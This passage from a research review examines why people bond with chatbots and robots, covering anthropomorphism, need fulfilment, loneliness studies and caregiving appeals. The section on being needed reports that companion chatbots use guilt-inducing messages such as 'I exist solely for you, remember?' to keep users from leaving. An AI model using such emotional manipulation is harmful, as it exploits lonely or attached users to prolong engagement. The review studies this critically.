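People can also bond with a machine without being willing to say that it has a mind. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of companion chatbot users, struggled with having deep emotional attachments to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities such as sentience. But what people say may not reflect everything they perceived. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, compare the perception of a chatbot to an optical illusion that flips between a machine and a social being during a conversation. If they are right, a single rating afterwards records the person's overall impression and may miss moments when the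 chatbot felt like someone.

### Who sees a person in a machine

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why some people anthropomorphise more than others. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about anything else, so they tend to reason from that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if a face or voice brings it to mind. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a machine as if it had intentions is a quick way to do that. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company, which can lead people to find a companion in whatever is available.

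Wim's robot stops counting when he leaves the camera's view. An engineer would know that it had lost track of him. Wim doesn't know this and wants to predict what the robot will do next, so he may decide that it is waiting for him. He may also prefer that explanation because he lives alone. Els has plenty of company and no exercises to finish, so she has less reason to think about the robot this way.

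If the account is right, perceived human-likeness depends partly on what a person needs, so two of the four causes in the theory of affective bonding are not independent. A lonely person might bond with a robot because it seems human, or loneliness might lead them both to see it as human and to bond with it.

The part of Epley's account that concerns knowledge is hard to test. Göbel, Betke and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with chatbots, or used them more often, saw them as somewhat more human-like. Familiarity explained 6.2% of the variation and frequency of use 5.4%. Göbel and colleagues consider this in line with Epley's account. But Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo expected people to rely less on the human template as they learn how a non-human thing works, which seems to predict the opposite. The finding is compatible with that prediction if daily use teaches people very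 little about how a chatbot works, which is probably the case. People may also use chatbots more because they already find them human-like.

### A three-week trial with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested preregistered hypotheses about the social part of the account. They recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

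On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated their chatbot or game on 22 items, which Guingrich and Graziano averaged into one anthropomorphism score. Some items cover the capacity to feel (pain, hunger, love), consciousness, and agency, such as the ability to plan or remember. For seven others, participants gave an overall impression on sliders such as "Machinelike" to "Humanlike". Because the score combines mind perception with general human-likeness, a user who thinks that Replika remembers everything and feels nothing may get the same score as one who finds it vaguely lifelike in every respect.

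People with a stronger desire to connect anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of .40), but loneliness on the first day did not predict anthropomorphism (.03). Guingrich and Graziano measured the desire to connect by asking how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to right then. They suggest that the usual loneliness scale measures a lack of contact but not the motivation to seek it, and that people who have been lonely for a long time may be wary of others. Earlier findings on loneliness are mixed. They cite work by Eyssel and Reich in which people who wrote about a lonely time anthropomorphised a robot more, and work by Bartz and colleagues in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness. People in the control group attributed some mental qualities even to the word games, but their desire for company did not predict how much (.07).

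In an exploratory analysis, Guingrich and Graziano used a conservative statistical method to choose among 29 user characteristics measured on the first day. It kept six, which together explained about a third of the variation in anthropomorphism. One was the desire to connect, and the other five were beliefs or attitudes about AI, such as how much agency a person thought AI had. Much of what users saw in Replika thus reflected opinions they held before the trial.

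The randomly assigned chatbot and control groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. People in the chatbot group reported a greater desire to connect on day 7 (an average of 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 in the control group) and on day 14, but the difference was gone by day 21.

Guingrich and Graziano then looked within the chatbot group. People who wanted to connect more on day 1 anthropomorphised Replika more (*a* = 0.54), and people who anthropomorphised it more reported that it had a greater impact on their social interactions and relationships (*b* = 0.30). The mediated effect, *ab*, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), out of a total effect of 0.29. The reported impact was mostly positive, but anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on a more detailed, 18-item scale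 of social health.

This mediation does not explain an effect of being given a chatbot, because there was no overall effect on these outcomes. People were also not randomly assigned to see Replika as more human, so the link between anthropomorphism and impact is an ordinary correlation between answers to the same surveys. The link was just as strong in the control group, which played word games (*b* = 0.31). It seems unlikely that seeing Wordle as human improved people's friendships. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to whatever they have spent three weeks doing.

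The trial is sometimes relevant to debates about attachment to chatbots, but it measured social effects and included no scale of bonding. Guingrich and Graziano report, under the heading of attachment, whether people continued their daily task after the trial. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered had continued (22%), compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). This is good evidence that Replika was less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought it out. It is a poor measure of bonding, because it would imply that the control group had grown attached to word games.

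### Does human-likeness predict attachment?

Larger-scale evidence on perceived human-likeness comes from people who already use chatbots. In *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, Rupprechter and Dienlin (2025) surveyed 550 users from 64 countries in a preregistered study, and their revised analysis covers 598 users. Perceived human-likeness strongly predicted attachment. Part of the effect ran through gratifications (what users get out of the chatbot, such as support or entertainment) and through how users interacted with it. The survey was conducted only once, so the order of these steps is an assumption.

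The result also depends on a broad definition of human-likeness. Rupprechter and Dienlin combined anthropomorphism, authenticity and social presence (the sense of being with someone) into a single overarching factor. It is therefore unclear which of the three accounts for the result, though an earlier study that treated two of them separately gives a hint.

*The Character Code* (Rupprechter, 2024) analysed answers from 163 users of Character.AI, a platform on which people mostly talk to fictional characters and celebrities. Users rated anthropomorphism on scales such as artificial to lifelike. The authenticity items covered, for instance, whether the chatbot was the same as other people's or tuned to the user's own preferences. Authenticity predicted parasocial interaction fairly well (standardised coefficient .33), while anthropomorphism hardly did (.07, not significant). Parasocial interaction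 in turn predicted attachment (.73).

Lifelikeness may still have made a difference. The predictors overlap so much that the others together account for about 58% of the variation in anthropomorphism (variance inflation factor = 2.38; 1 − 1/2.38 ≈ 0.58). The coefficient of .07 therefore describes only what anthropomorphism adds among users who give similar answers about authenticity and about what they want from the chatbot. The .73 is also easy to overinterpret, because the parasocial interaction scale contains statements such as "My chatbot is like my friend", which come close to describing the bond itself. The scale also covers the feeling of dealing with a real person, so the mediator already includes some human-likeness.

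Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about the larger survey. If users become attached to a chatbot because it is tuned to them, it is a stretch to call this an effect of human-likeness, since objects can be tuned to their owners too. The finding comes from a small sample from one platform, recruited through Reddit and Instagram, so it may not hold elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues, who validated a new scale with 375 people, found that anthropomorphism was the strongest predictor of how people orient themselves towards AI as an attachment figure, although such an orientation is not the same as a bond with a particular partner.

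An experiment reported in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* suggests that researchers could also confuse responsiveness with human-likeness. The experimenters gave a chatbot hidden instructions to be warm and empathetic, to be factual and unemotional, or to behave in its default way, and let people talk with it for eight minutes about anything they liked. The warm version seemed more human-like and left people feeling closer to it, but the main link between the style and the closeness was how responsive the chatbot seemed. Warm human conversation is responsive almost by definition, so testing whether people need the humanity or only the responsiveness would require a chatbot that is highly responsive but plainly a machine.

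### Which kind of mind matters

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried to change what people believed about a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. They recruited 46 passers-by at places such as fairs and a museum. Half read that Jackie, a Replika companion, would draw its answers from a database and simulate social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". The others read that Jackie would reflect, respond thoughtfully and offer connection based on a "deep mind and emotion". Everyone then talked with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

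The ratings used two dimensions from Banks's machine companionship scale. Connective coordination is the feeling of being in step with the partner and caring for each other. Eudaimonic exchange is the feeling that the connection inspires or improves the person. Most people were sceptical, with ratings averaging 2.55 for coordination and 3.29 for exchange on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read the minded description rated coordination higher (a medium-sized effect, *p* = .04), but there was no sign of a difference for exchange (*p* = .57).

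The experiment could not show which kind of mind matters, because the minded AI was described as both thinking and feeling. Banks and Li therefore examined what participants had believed about AI before reading the description. Participants who believed AI can feel tended to rate coordination higher, and those who believed it can think and plan tended to rate exchange higher. Banks and Li infer that companionship can form in two ways, through being in tune with an AI that seems to feel or through using an AI that seems to think as a resource for self-improvement.

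The idea is attractive and fits the difference between a friend who sits with someone after a funeral and one who gives good career advice, but the statistical support is less clear. Because the two companionship ratings were so closely correlated (.78), Banks and Li used them to predict the beliefs instead of the reverse, which they describe as an analytical convenience. The results show that coordination has a link with belief in feeling that exchange does not share, but they don't show which kind of mind better predicts each form of companionship. To test that, one would enter both beliefs together as predictors of coordination, and then of exchange, and compare their coefficients.

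The experimental half has problems as well. The descriptions may not have changed people's beliefs much. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read the minded description chose a label for Jackie that implied a mind, compared with 6 of the 23 who had read the mindless one. With groups this small, that gap could be chance (*p* = .07). People who read the minded description were also promised "a warm personality" and "meaningful social connections", which is close to telling them that Jackie is good company before asking whether they agree. A fairer version would describe a mind that was clever and sensitive but rather cold.

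People rated only the potential for companionship after fifteen minutes, which is well short of a bond. The experiment does show a way to separate belief from behaviour, which design studies cannot do. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) used labels for a similar purpose. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when people believed it was human. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the partner matter, but weaker evidence for the theory of affective bonding, which is about people who know they are dealing with a machine and still see something human in it.

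### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori gave the best-known reason to doubt that more human-likeness is always better, which the theory's claim seems to imply. He proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot as it looks more human, until it looks almost but not quite human. Affinity then drops sharply into eeriness and recovers only as the robot approaches the appearance of a healthy person. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

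If the curve has this shape, no single coefficient can describe the effect of human-likeness. A study that compared a box on wheels with a cartoonish humanoid would find that human-likeness helps. A study of cartoonish humanoids and realistic androids might find that it hurts, and one that mixed all three could find no effect. In 2016, Maya Mathur and David Reichling found a dip of roughly this kind when they asked people how much they liked the faces of 80 real robots, ranging from mechanical to nearly human. However, their participants were judging pictures of unfamiliar robots, and people may get used to a face they see regularly.

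Appearance may not be the only cause of the unease. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2012 that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan and act. Banks and Li, however, found that belief that AI can feel was associated with a greater sense of potential connection. The two findings are compatible if a machine that seems to feel increases both involvement and distance. A bonding questionnaire that covers only warmth and closeness would miss the distance.

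The uncanny valley may also apply to text chatbots, even though they have no face. Rüth and colleagues mention that empathic messages have irritated new users of chatbots, and suggest that this effect could be one reason. Guingrich and Graziano (2023) report evidence against this in *Chatbots as social companions*. They compared people who used companion chatbots with people who did not, and in both groups those who saw the chatbots as more conscious and human-like had more positive opinions of them.

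Including non-users in this comparison helps because surveys of users, such as Rupprechter and Dienlin's, miss people who have quit. Anyone whom a chatbot disturbed in the first week has probably deleted it and won't be asked how human it seems. The remaining users found human-likeness pleasant, or at least bearable. Such surveys can therefore show a steadily positive relation between human-likeness and attachment even if near-human chatbots put off a large share of the people who try them.

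### Does the bond come first?

People see human qualities in things they love, as when owners of old cars talk about their cars' moods. A user who has grown fond of a chatbot may likewise read more feeling into its messages and rate it as more human on a questionnaire. This would produce the same correlation that Rupprechter and Dienlin found, but with fondness causing the perceived human-likeness. A desire for company could also produce the correlation by making people both anthropomorphise a chatbot and grow fond of it, even if neither directly affected the other.

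Guingrich and Graziano's trial supports part of this alternative. Participants with a stronger desire to connect tended to see Replika as more human-like. They measured this desire before participants had used Replika, so anthropomorphizing the chatbot cannot have caused it. This is motivated perception, and affection could plausibly have the same effect. But the trial did not measure bonding, so it cannot show whether people who grew fond of Replika then came to see it as more human.

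Lara Christoforakos followed people's use of a chatbot for two weeks, and the results fit the theory better. The more intensely people interacted with the chatbot, the more human-like they found it, and they felt more socially connected to it as a result. This suggests that perceived human-likeness can grow with use. Feeling connected could also increase perceived human-likeness, since people who feel connected presumably interact more intensely.

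Researchers could separate the two directions by measuring both variables repeatedly. If *H* is perceived human-likeness and *B* the strength of the bond, a simple model for two successive weeks is:

*B*(next week) = *p* · *B*(this week) + *q* · *H*(this week)

*H*(next week) = *r* · *H*(this week) + *s* · *B*(this week)

The theory of affective bonding predicts that *q* is positive, meaning that if two people's bonds are equally strong today, the one who sees the partner as more human should have the stronger bond next week. If bonding makes the partner seem more human, *s* should be positive. Both could be positive, in which case bonding and perceived human-likeness would strengthen each other. The analysis would also have to compare each person with their own usual level. Otherwise, people who are both fond of chatbots and inclined to humanise everything could make *q* or *s* look positive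 even if neither variable changes the other.

In a five-week experiment, reported in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to talk to an AI system socially and emotionally every day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Reported attachment rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, and perceived empathy by 26. The researchers also tracked how human-like people found the AI, but they do not report this among the main increases. People who saw the AI as more human tended to be more attached to it. Human-likeness may help to predict who will bond, while the growth of a bond from week to week may depend more on something else, such as feeling understood.

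## Need fulfilment

If feeling understood helps a bond grow, that may be because people need to feel understood. More broadly, according to the theory of affective bonding, people grow fond of an artificial partner when it satisfies a need. To be precise, this claim must specify which needs matter, and researchers have drawn their lists of needs from several bodies of work.

### Which needs

In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have a basic drive to belong. Satisfying it takes frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, in lasting relationships where each side cares about the other's welfare. A chatbot can provide contact at any hour, but it can meet the other conditions only if believing that someone cares is enough. Baumeister and Leary also expected that people with enough close relationships would seek fewer new ones, and that a new relationship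 could make up for a lost one. If relationships can replace one another, a need to belong does not easily explain why someone would become attached to one particular chatbot.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory adds needs that have less to do with company. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) describe its three needs as autonomy (acting willingly and expressing oneself authentically), competence (acting effectively) and relatedness (connection and acceptance). Relatedness is close to belonging, but a person can feel competent alone. Wim's robot could serve his need for competence just by helping him complete his exercises, even if he never thought of it as company.

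The need for security comes from attachment theory. In *Human-AI attachment*, Shu, Lai and He (2026) identify emotional support and physical protection as the needs most closely tied to attachment. Their example of protection is the bomb-disposal robot. Soldiers who worked with these robots have reported sadness when one did not return from a mission, although nobody had designed the robots to be companions.

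People may also need to give care. Attachment researchers describe a caregiving system that works alongside the attachment system and moves people to protect and comfort anyone who seems distressed or vulnerable. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions activate both systems. A machine can satisfy the wish to give care only if it seems to need something.

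The list of needs is so long that researchers can explain nearly any bond after the fact. For example, they could say that a robot that offered little company made its owner feel competent, or that the owner of a useless robot liked being needed. The claim that need fulfilment predicts bonding is testable only if researchers name the need in advance and measure it.

### Lacking something and getting it

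Wim lives alone and lacks company when his robot arrives. Six weeks later, he may feel that the robot provides it. Researchers often call both the initial lack and the later feeling of fulfilment "need", but they are different variables and should predict different things. Wanting company is a third variable. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, people who wanted to connect saw the chatbot as more human, but people who were merely lonely did not.

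Suppose *L* is how much a person lacks something and *F* is how far they feel that the partner supplies it. A simple model of the strength of the bond, *B*, is:

*B* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃*LF*

The theory of affective bonding requires *b*₂ to be positive. Konijn's remarks about extremely lonely people who marry robots suggest that *b*₃ should be positive too, meaning that the same amount of fulfilment strengthens the bond more for someone who gets little of it elsewhere. But *b*₁ could well be zero, since lonely people have no reason to bond with a chatbot that doesn't relieve their loneliness. A study that measures only loneliness and finds no link with bonding is therefore weak evidence against the theory. A study that measures only fulfilment is also weak evidence, because people tend to say that things they enjoy meet their needs.

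Shu and colleagues model attachment to an AI system as a sequence from lack to fulfilment. It begins with *functional expectation*, the user's belief that the system will be able to do something for them. Their example is a socially anxious person who downloads a chatbot in the hope of practising self-expression without being rejected. In the next stage, *emotional evaluation*, the user talks to the chatbot and finds out whether it meets that hope. If it gives generic advice, the relationship may end there. If it replies warmly and promptly, the user feels accepted, and this good feeling helps sustain the relationship. After enough such exchanges comes *establishing representations*, in which the experience forms what Bowlby called an internal working model, a set of lasting expectations about whether a figure will respond and whether one deserves a response. These expectations then shape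 what the user hopes for the next time.

Under the model, researchers need to ask people what they expect before they start and what they got afterwards, which surveys of existing users cannot do. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still lacks direct empirical evidence. It also does not easily explain loyalty to one partner, because they describe the attachment as being to AI systems in the abstract rather than to a specific individual, and expect the anxious user's new confidence to influence how that user approaches similar applications. Someone who had passed through all three stages might have learned only that chatbots are good listeners, and switch to a cheaper one.

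*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of why people use AI companions, proposes a cycle in which needs draw users to particular technical features, and those features satisfy the needs once users see them as qualities of a relationship. A stored chat log, for instance, is only a database function until the user feels remembered by it. If this is right, a chatbot should meet social needs better when it seems more like a person. Two surveys from 2026 measured both how much a chatbot seemed like a person and how well it met social needs.

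### The need to belong

In *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 559 undergraduates on paper in their classrooms in May 2025 and kept 473 responses. The students were about 19 on average, and two thirds used AI every day. They rated how human-like, likeable and emotionally supportive they found the AI tool they used most often. They also completed a Chinese version of the Need to Belong Scale, which includes statements such as "I want others to accept me".

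Tian and colleagues fitted a model in which human-likeness predicts liking, liking predicts perceived support, and perceived support predicts the need to belong. Each standardised coefficient is the expected difference in one variable, in standard deviations, when another variable differs by one standard deviation.

- Students who saw the AI as more human liked it more (.57).
- Those who liked it more felt more supported by it (.60), and human-likeness added a little to this (.19).
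- The need to belong was stronger in students who felt more supported (.25), liked the AI more (.14) and saw it as more human (.13).

Multiplying along each route gives about .08 through liking alone, .05 through support alone and .09 through liking and then support. Together with the direct link of .13, these make up the total association of .34 between human-likeness and the need to belong. (Tian and colleagues' own figures for the three routes are .05, .03 and .05, apparently in the questionnaires' raw units.)

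The last step in the chain is odd because its outcome is how strongly a student needs to belong, which Tian and colleagues repeatedly distinguish from whether the AI satisfies that need. Finding a chatbot likeable seems unlikely to make a student want more acceptance from other people. The reverse order is more plausible, and they allow for it. Students who badly want to belong may be quicker to see the AI as humanlike, as Epley's account of sociality motivation predicts. Read that way, the survey gives the theory of affective bonding some modest support. Students with a stronger need to belong liked their AI more (a correlation of .39) and felt more supported by it (.42), even though many were presumably rating a general-purpose assistant.

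The order of the variables in the middle of the chain is open to the same doubt. Tian and colleagues put liking before support, reasoning that people come to like an AI and then interpret its replies charitably. Konijn and colleagues would expect support to come first. The two ratings correlate at .71, and because students gave both in a single sitting, the data fit either order. The questionnaire may not separate the four variables cleanly, since the comparative fit index of the measurement model is .838, well below the usual .90. A model that merges liking with support fits worse still (.758), so students did draw some distinction between an AI they liked and one that supported them.

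### Need satisfaction, loneliness and dependence

Liu and colleagues measured need satisfaction itself, using six statements about how people felt during the interaction. Each need in self-determination theory had two statements, such as "I feel accepted and accompanied" for relatedness. Between February and April 2026 they recruited people from AI companion communities on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and analysed 666 of 802 questionnaires. Four fifths of these respondents were 35 or younger. A third mainly used AI for role-play or a virtual romance, and another third for psychological support or confiding.

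The outcome was "problematic emotional dependence", which was measured on a non-clinical scale and differs in important ways from a bond. Some of the scale's six statements concern loss of control, such as having tried to cut down and failed. Others could come from a bonding questionnaire, such as those about having "a special emotional attachment" to the AI companion and about the companion being one that "really understands me as a person". A high score could therefore come from someone with a strong bond, a bad habit or both.

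People who found their companion more human-like felt that it met their needs better (.57), and those whose needs it met better were more dependent on it (.32). Human-likeness was also directly associated with dependence (.39). The indirect association through need fulfilment is .57 × .32, or .18, about a third of the total association between human-likeness and dependence (.39 + .18 = .57). Similar wording across the measures probably accounts for part of these figures. One statement about human-likeness is that the companion's emotional expressions make the user feel that it "truly cares about me", which is hard to tell apart from feeling accepted or understood.

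The survey also does not show which need matters. Liu and colleagues tried to separate autonomy, competence and relatedness, but the three correlated at between .976 and .995. People who felt accepted by the companion also reported feeling free and capable with it. With only two statements per need and correlations that high, the questionnaire measured something closer to general satisfaction than to three distinct needs.

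Loneliness, unlike satisfaction, had almost no association with dependence in the full model (coefficient .016). In simple correlations, however, lonelier people were slightly more dependent (.19) and noticeably more likely to say that the companion met their needs (.34). The association between loneliness and dependence becomes negligible only when the model compares people who are equally satisfied. One would expect this pattern if *b*₁ were zero and loneliness affected dependence by giving the companion something to satisfy, though a one-off survey can't show that it happened in that order.

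Liu and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction predicts dependence more strongly among lonelier users (*b*₃). The interaction coefficient was .086, so the slope linking satisfaction to dependence is about .317 + .086 × loneliness, with loneliness in standard deviations from the average. The slope is roughly .23 for someone one standard deviation less lonely than average and .40 for someone one standard deviation lonelier. The size of this effect depends heavily on which users are in the analysis.

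| Users | Number | Interaction coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 666 | .086 | .026 to .146 |
| Five named companion platforms together | 583 | .057 | −.007 to .121 |
| Maoxiang | 114 | .173 | .039 to .307 |
| Replika | 96 | .104 | −.066 to .274 |
| Zhumengdao | 134 | .102 | −.036 to .240 |
| Xingye | 144 | −.048 | −.178 to .082 |
| Character.AI | 95 | −.085 | −.265 to .096 |
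| All other platforms | 83 | .373 | .192 to .553 |

The 83 people on other platforms raise the overall figure a good deal. Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that the interaction is absent on the five named platforms, because the interval for those users still includes .086. But their title also goes too far in the other direction by describing lonely users as being at amplified risk. They found nearly the same interaction (.084) when they replaced loneliness with attachment anxiety. This is weak confirmation because the two overlap considerably, but it suggests that a lack of confidence in other people may matter as much as a lack of company.

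### Feeling understood

To show that meeting a need brings someone closer to a machine, researchers have to vary what the machine provides. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) varied responsiveness. Perceived partner responsiveness, a term from research on human intimacy, is the sense that the other party understands, validates and cares about you. It is probably as close as an experiment can get to observing a social need being met.

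In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a warm chatbot, a deliberately unemotional factual one, or a default version. People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it than people who talked to the other two did. They also felt a stronger sense of belonging and of meaningful existence, PsyPost reports. The default version did about as well as the factual one, so fluent conversation was not enough to create much closeness, at least in the version of the model the researchers used. Telari notes that public chatbots have since moved towards the warmer style.

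The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the topic. The chatbot either made small talk or asked personal questions adapted from the Fast Friends procedure, an exercise that psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. Both came in a warm and an unemotional version. Warmth again increased closeness. Personal questions increased it only indirectly. People who were asked them disclosed more, people who disclosed more felt that the chatbot was more responsive to them, and those who felt this also felt closer to it.

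Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's style and the questions, so differences between the groups are good evidence of cause. The evidence for the intermediate steps, such as feeling understood, is weaker because these were not randomly assigned. Participants who had come to like the chatbot may well have rated it as more responsive as a result. The deep questions help separate responsiveness from human-likeness because they changed what users revealed without changing the chatbot's manner.

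The experiments also don't show whether warmth works by meeting an unmet need or simply pleases everyone equally. Researchers could test this by making half the participants feel left out, for instance in a rigged online game where the other players stop passing them the ball, and then giving everyone the same warm chatbot. If the excluded participants felt closer to it than the others did, their need would have made a difference. Otherwise, "need fulfilment" would just mean that people respond well to warmth.

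In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (2024), Folk, Yu and Dunn tested whether a supportive response has to come from a human. They had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. How supportively the partner responded affected how participants felt afterwards, but the partner's supposed identity did not. Research on harder subjects is less encouraging for machines. Kleinert et al. cite work in which people preferred AI-written over human-written responses to an emotional situation until they learned the source, and then preferred the human ones. Perhaps people are happy for a machine to congratulate them but want sympathy from someone who has also been through difficult times. These studies didn't test that explanation.

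### Does loneliness lead to AI companionship or follow from it?

Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and using chatbots may also make people lonelier. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for both effects in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months.

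Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots at the next. Increases in use also predicted increases in isolation four months later. However, the evidence that isolation and use reinforce each other depends on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, low connection again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

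Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting would hardly change it, whereas feelings of isolation come and go. This explanation is reasonable, but she offers it after seeing the results, and the analyses were exploratory. Something else in a person's life could also raise both isolation and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup, but they could not ask about everything. Breakups tended to lower social connection without increasing chatbot use.

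The finding that loneliness preceded social use of chatbots is the more useful of the two findings for a theory of bonding, because it fits the idea that people come to the machine with an existing need. But people can turn to a chatbot without bonding with it. Folk and Dunn counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use, and many people ask for such advice without growing fond of the adviser.

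Randomised trials have found little evidence that chatbots increase or reduce loneliness over time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different combinations of text or voice and personal or impersonal conversation for four weeks. The conditions made no significant difference to loneliness or emotional dependence. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results cannot show how using one compares with not using one.

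Ruo-Ning Li, working with Folk, Dunn and others, compared a chatbot with alternatives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how Li's team had first-year students text a random fellow student, text "Sam", a chatbot the team had designed as an ideal supportive friend, or keep a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely over time, and Sam did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. Either could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage, though one might still expect a chatbot that relieves loneliness to do better than a journal.

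Yet chatbots do relieve loneliness temporarily. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced momentary loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube or journaling, mainly because people felt heard. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't increase. Folk's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?*, compares AI companions to "social junk food" for this reason.

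A person could feel better every evening after talking to a chatbot and be just as lonely the next afternoon. If the bond depends on feeling that a need is met, this pattern might strengthen it, because the chatbot keeps relieving a need that never goes away. Someone who stopped being lonely might lose interest. A strong bond would therefore be poor evidence that a chatbot had improved anyone's social life.

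Surveys of committed users are consistent with this reading but do not prove it. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, whereas neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The companions may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have had the most to confide.

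### Being needed

AI companions can give people company, understanding and a sense of competence. De Freitas argues that they also build attachment by appealing for care. In his comparison with other things people get attached to, pets and people also make such appeals, while possessions and celebrities generally don't. AI companions do so because companies make them behave as if they had troubles and feelings of their own. If a companion seems hurt when a user wants to stop talking, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone in apparent need.

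An audit he cites found that all five major companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics made people in a general sample stay longer. Most of these people presumably had no bond with the chatbot, so guilt or curiosity may be enough to prolong a conversation.

In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said that their companions often expressed needs, which made them feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being. Some found it unnatural when the AI abruptly turned the conversation to itself, but sometimes comforted it anyway. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though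 I knew it was not real".

Another user in the same study praised chatbots as partners "who never ask for anything in return". This complicates the caregiving argument, since some people evidently like chatbots because they make no demands. Caring for a chatbot and being free of demands may appeal to different users, or to the same user at different times. A company that makes its chatbot needier could therefore drive away users who wanted a rest from other people's needs.

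Ki Joon Kim and colleagues compared the two roles directly in an older experiment, described in Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler popularity contest*. People met either a robot that took care of them or one that they had to take care of. The caregiving robot had more social presence, and people were more likely to attribute human qualities to it. This suggests that being needed may not create a stronger bond than being cared for.

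This result counts against the idea that neediness makes a machine seem more like someone. It is weaker evidence against De Freitas's main claim, that apparent need makes a companion hard to leave, because Kim's team measured how present and human the robot seemed, and nobody had to abandon it. A single encounter also gives people little time to feel responsible for a machine. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, needed feeding and did almost nothing for its owner, yet many children became devoted to it over weeks of feeding it. A fairer comparison would give people one of three robots for the same number of weeks: one they look after, one that looks after them, or one that only keeps them company. It would then measure how fond they are of the robot and how reluctant they are to give it back.

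De Freitas makes two predictions that nobody has tested yet. Guilt appeals should work better when researchers first increase people's attachment to the companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversation. And if companions displace human relationships, feelings of responsibility for the AI should account for part of that displacement even among people who are equally attached to it. Testing this would require measuring comfort and responsibility separately, which the HAABI cannot do because its emotional investment factor combines confiding in the AI with comforting it.

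## Emotion-driven realism: why a known machine can feel real

The user who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot also said that they knew it was not real. Konijn's theory of emotion-driven realism is meant to explain reactions like this. It claims that emotion makes a machine seem more real without changing the belief that it is a machine. To test this claim, researchers have to measure separately what people feel, how real the partner seems to them, and what they believe it is.

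Konijn and Hoorn (2020), in *Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness*, sum up the experience as "because I feel, I believe it's real". The wording is unfortunate, because they also say that people remain aware of dealing with a robot, though this awareness fades into the background and no longer seems relevant. Someone in that state would presumably still answer correctly if asked whether the robot was a machine. But the question would also remind them that it was, so using a questionnaire may weaken the experience being measured.

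### Belief, deception and playing along

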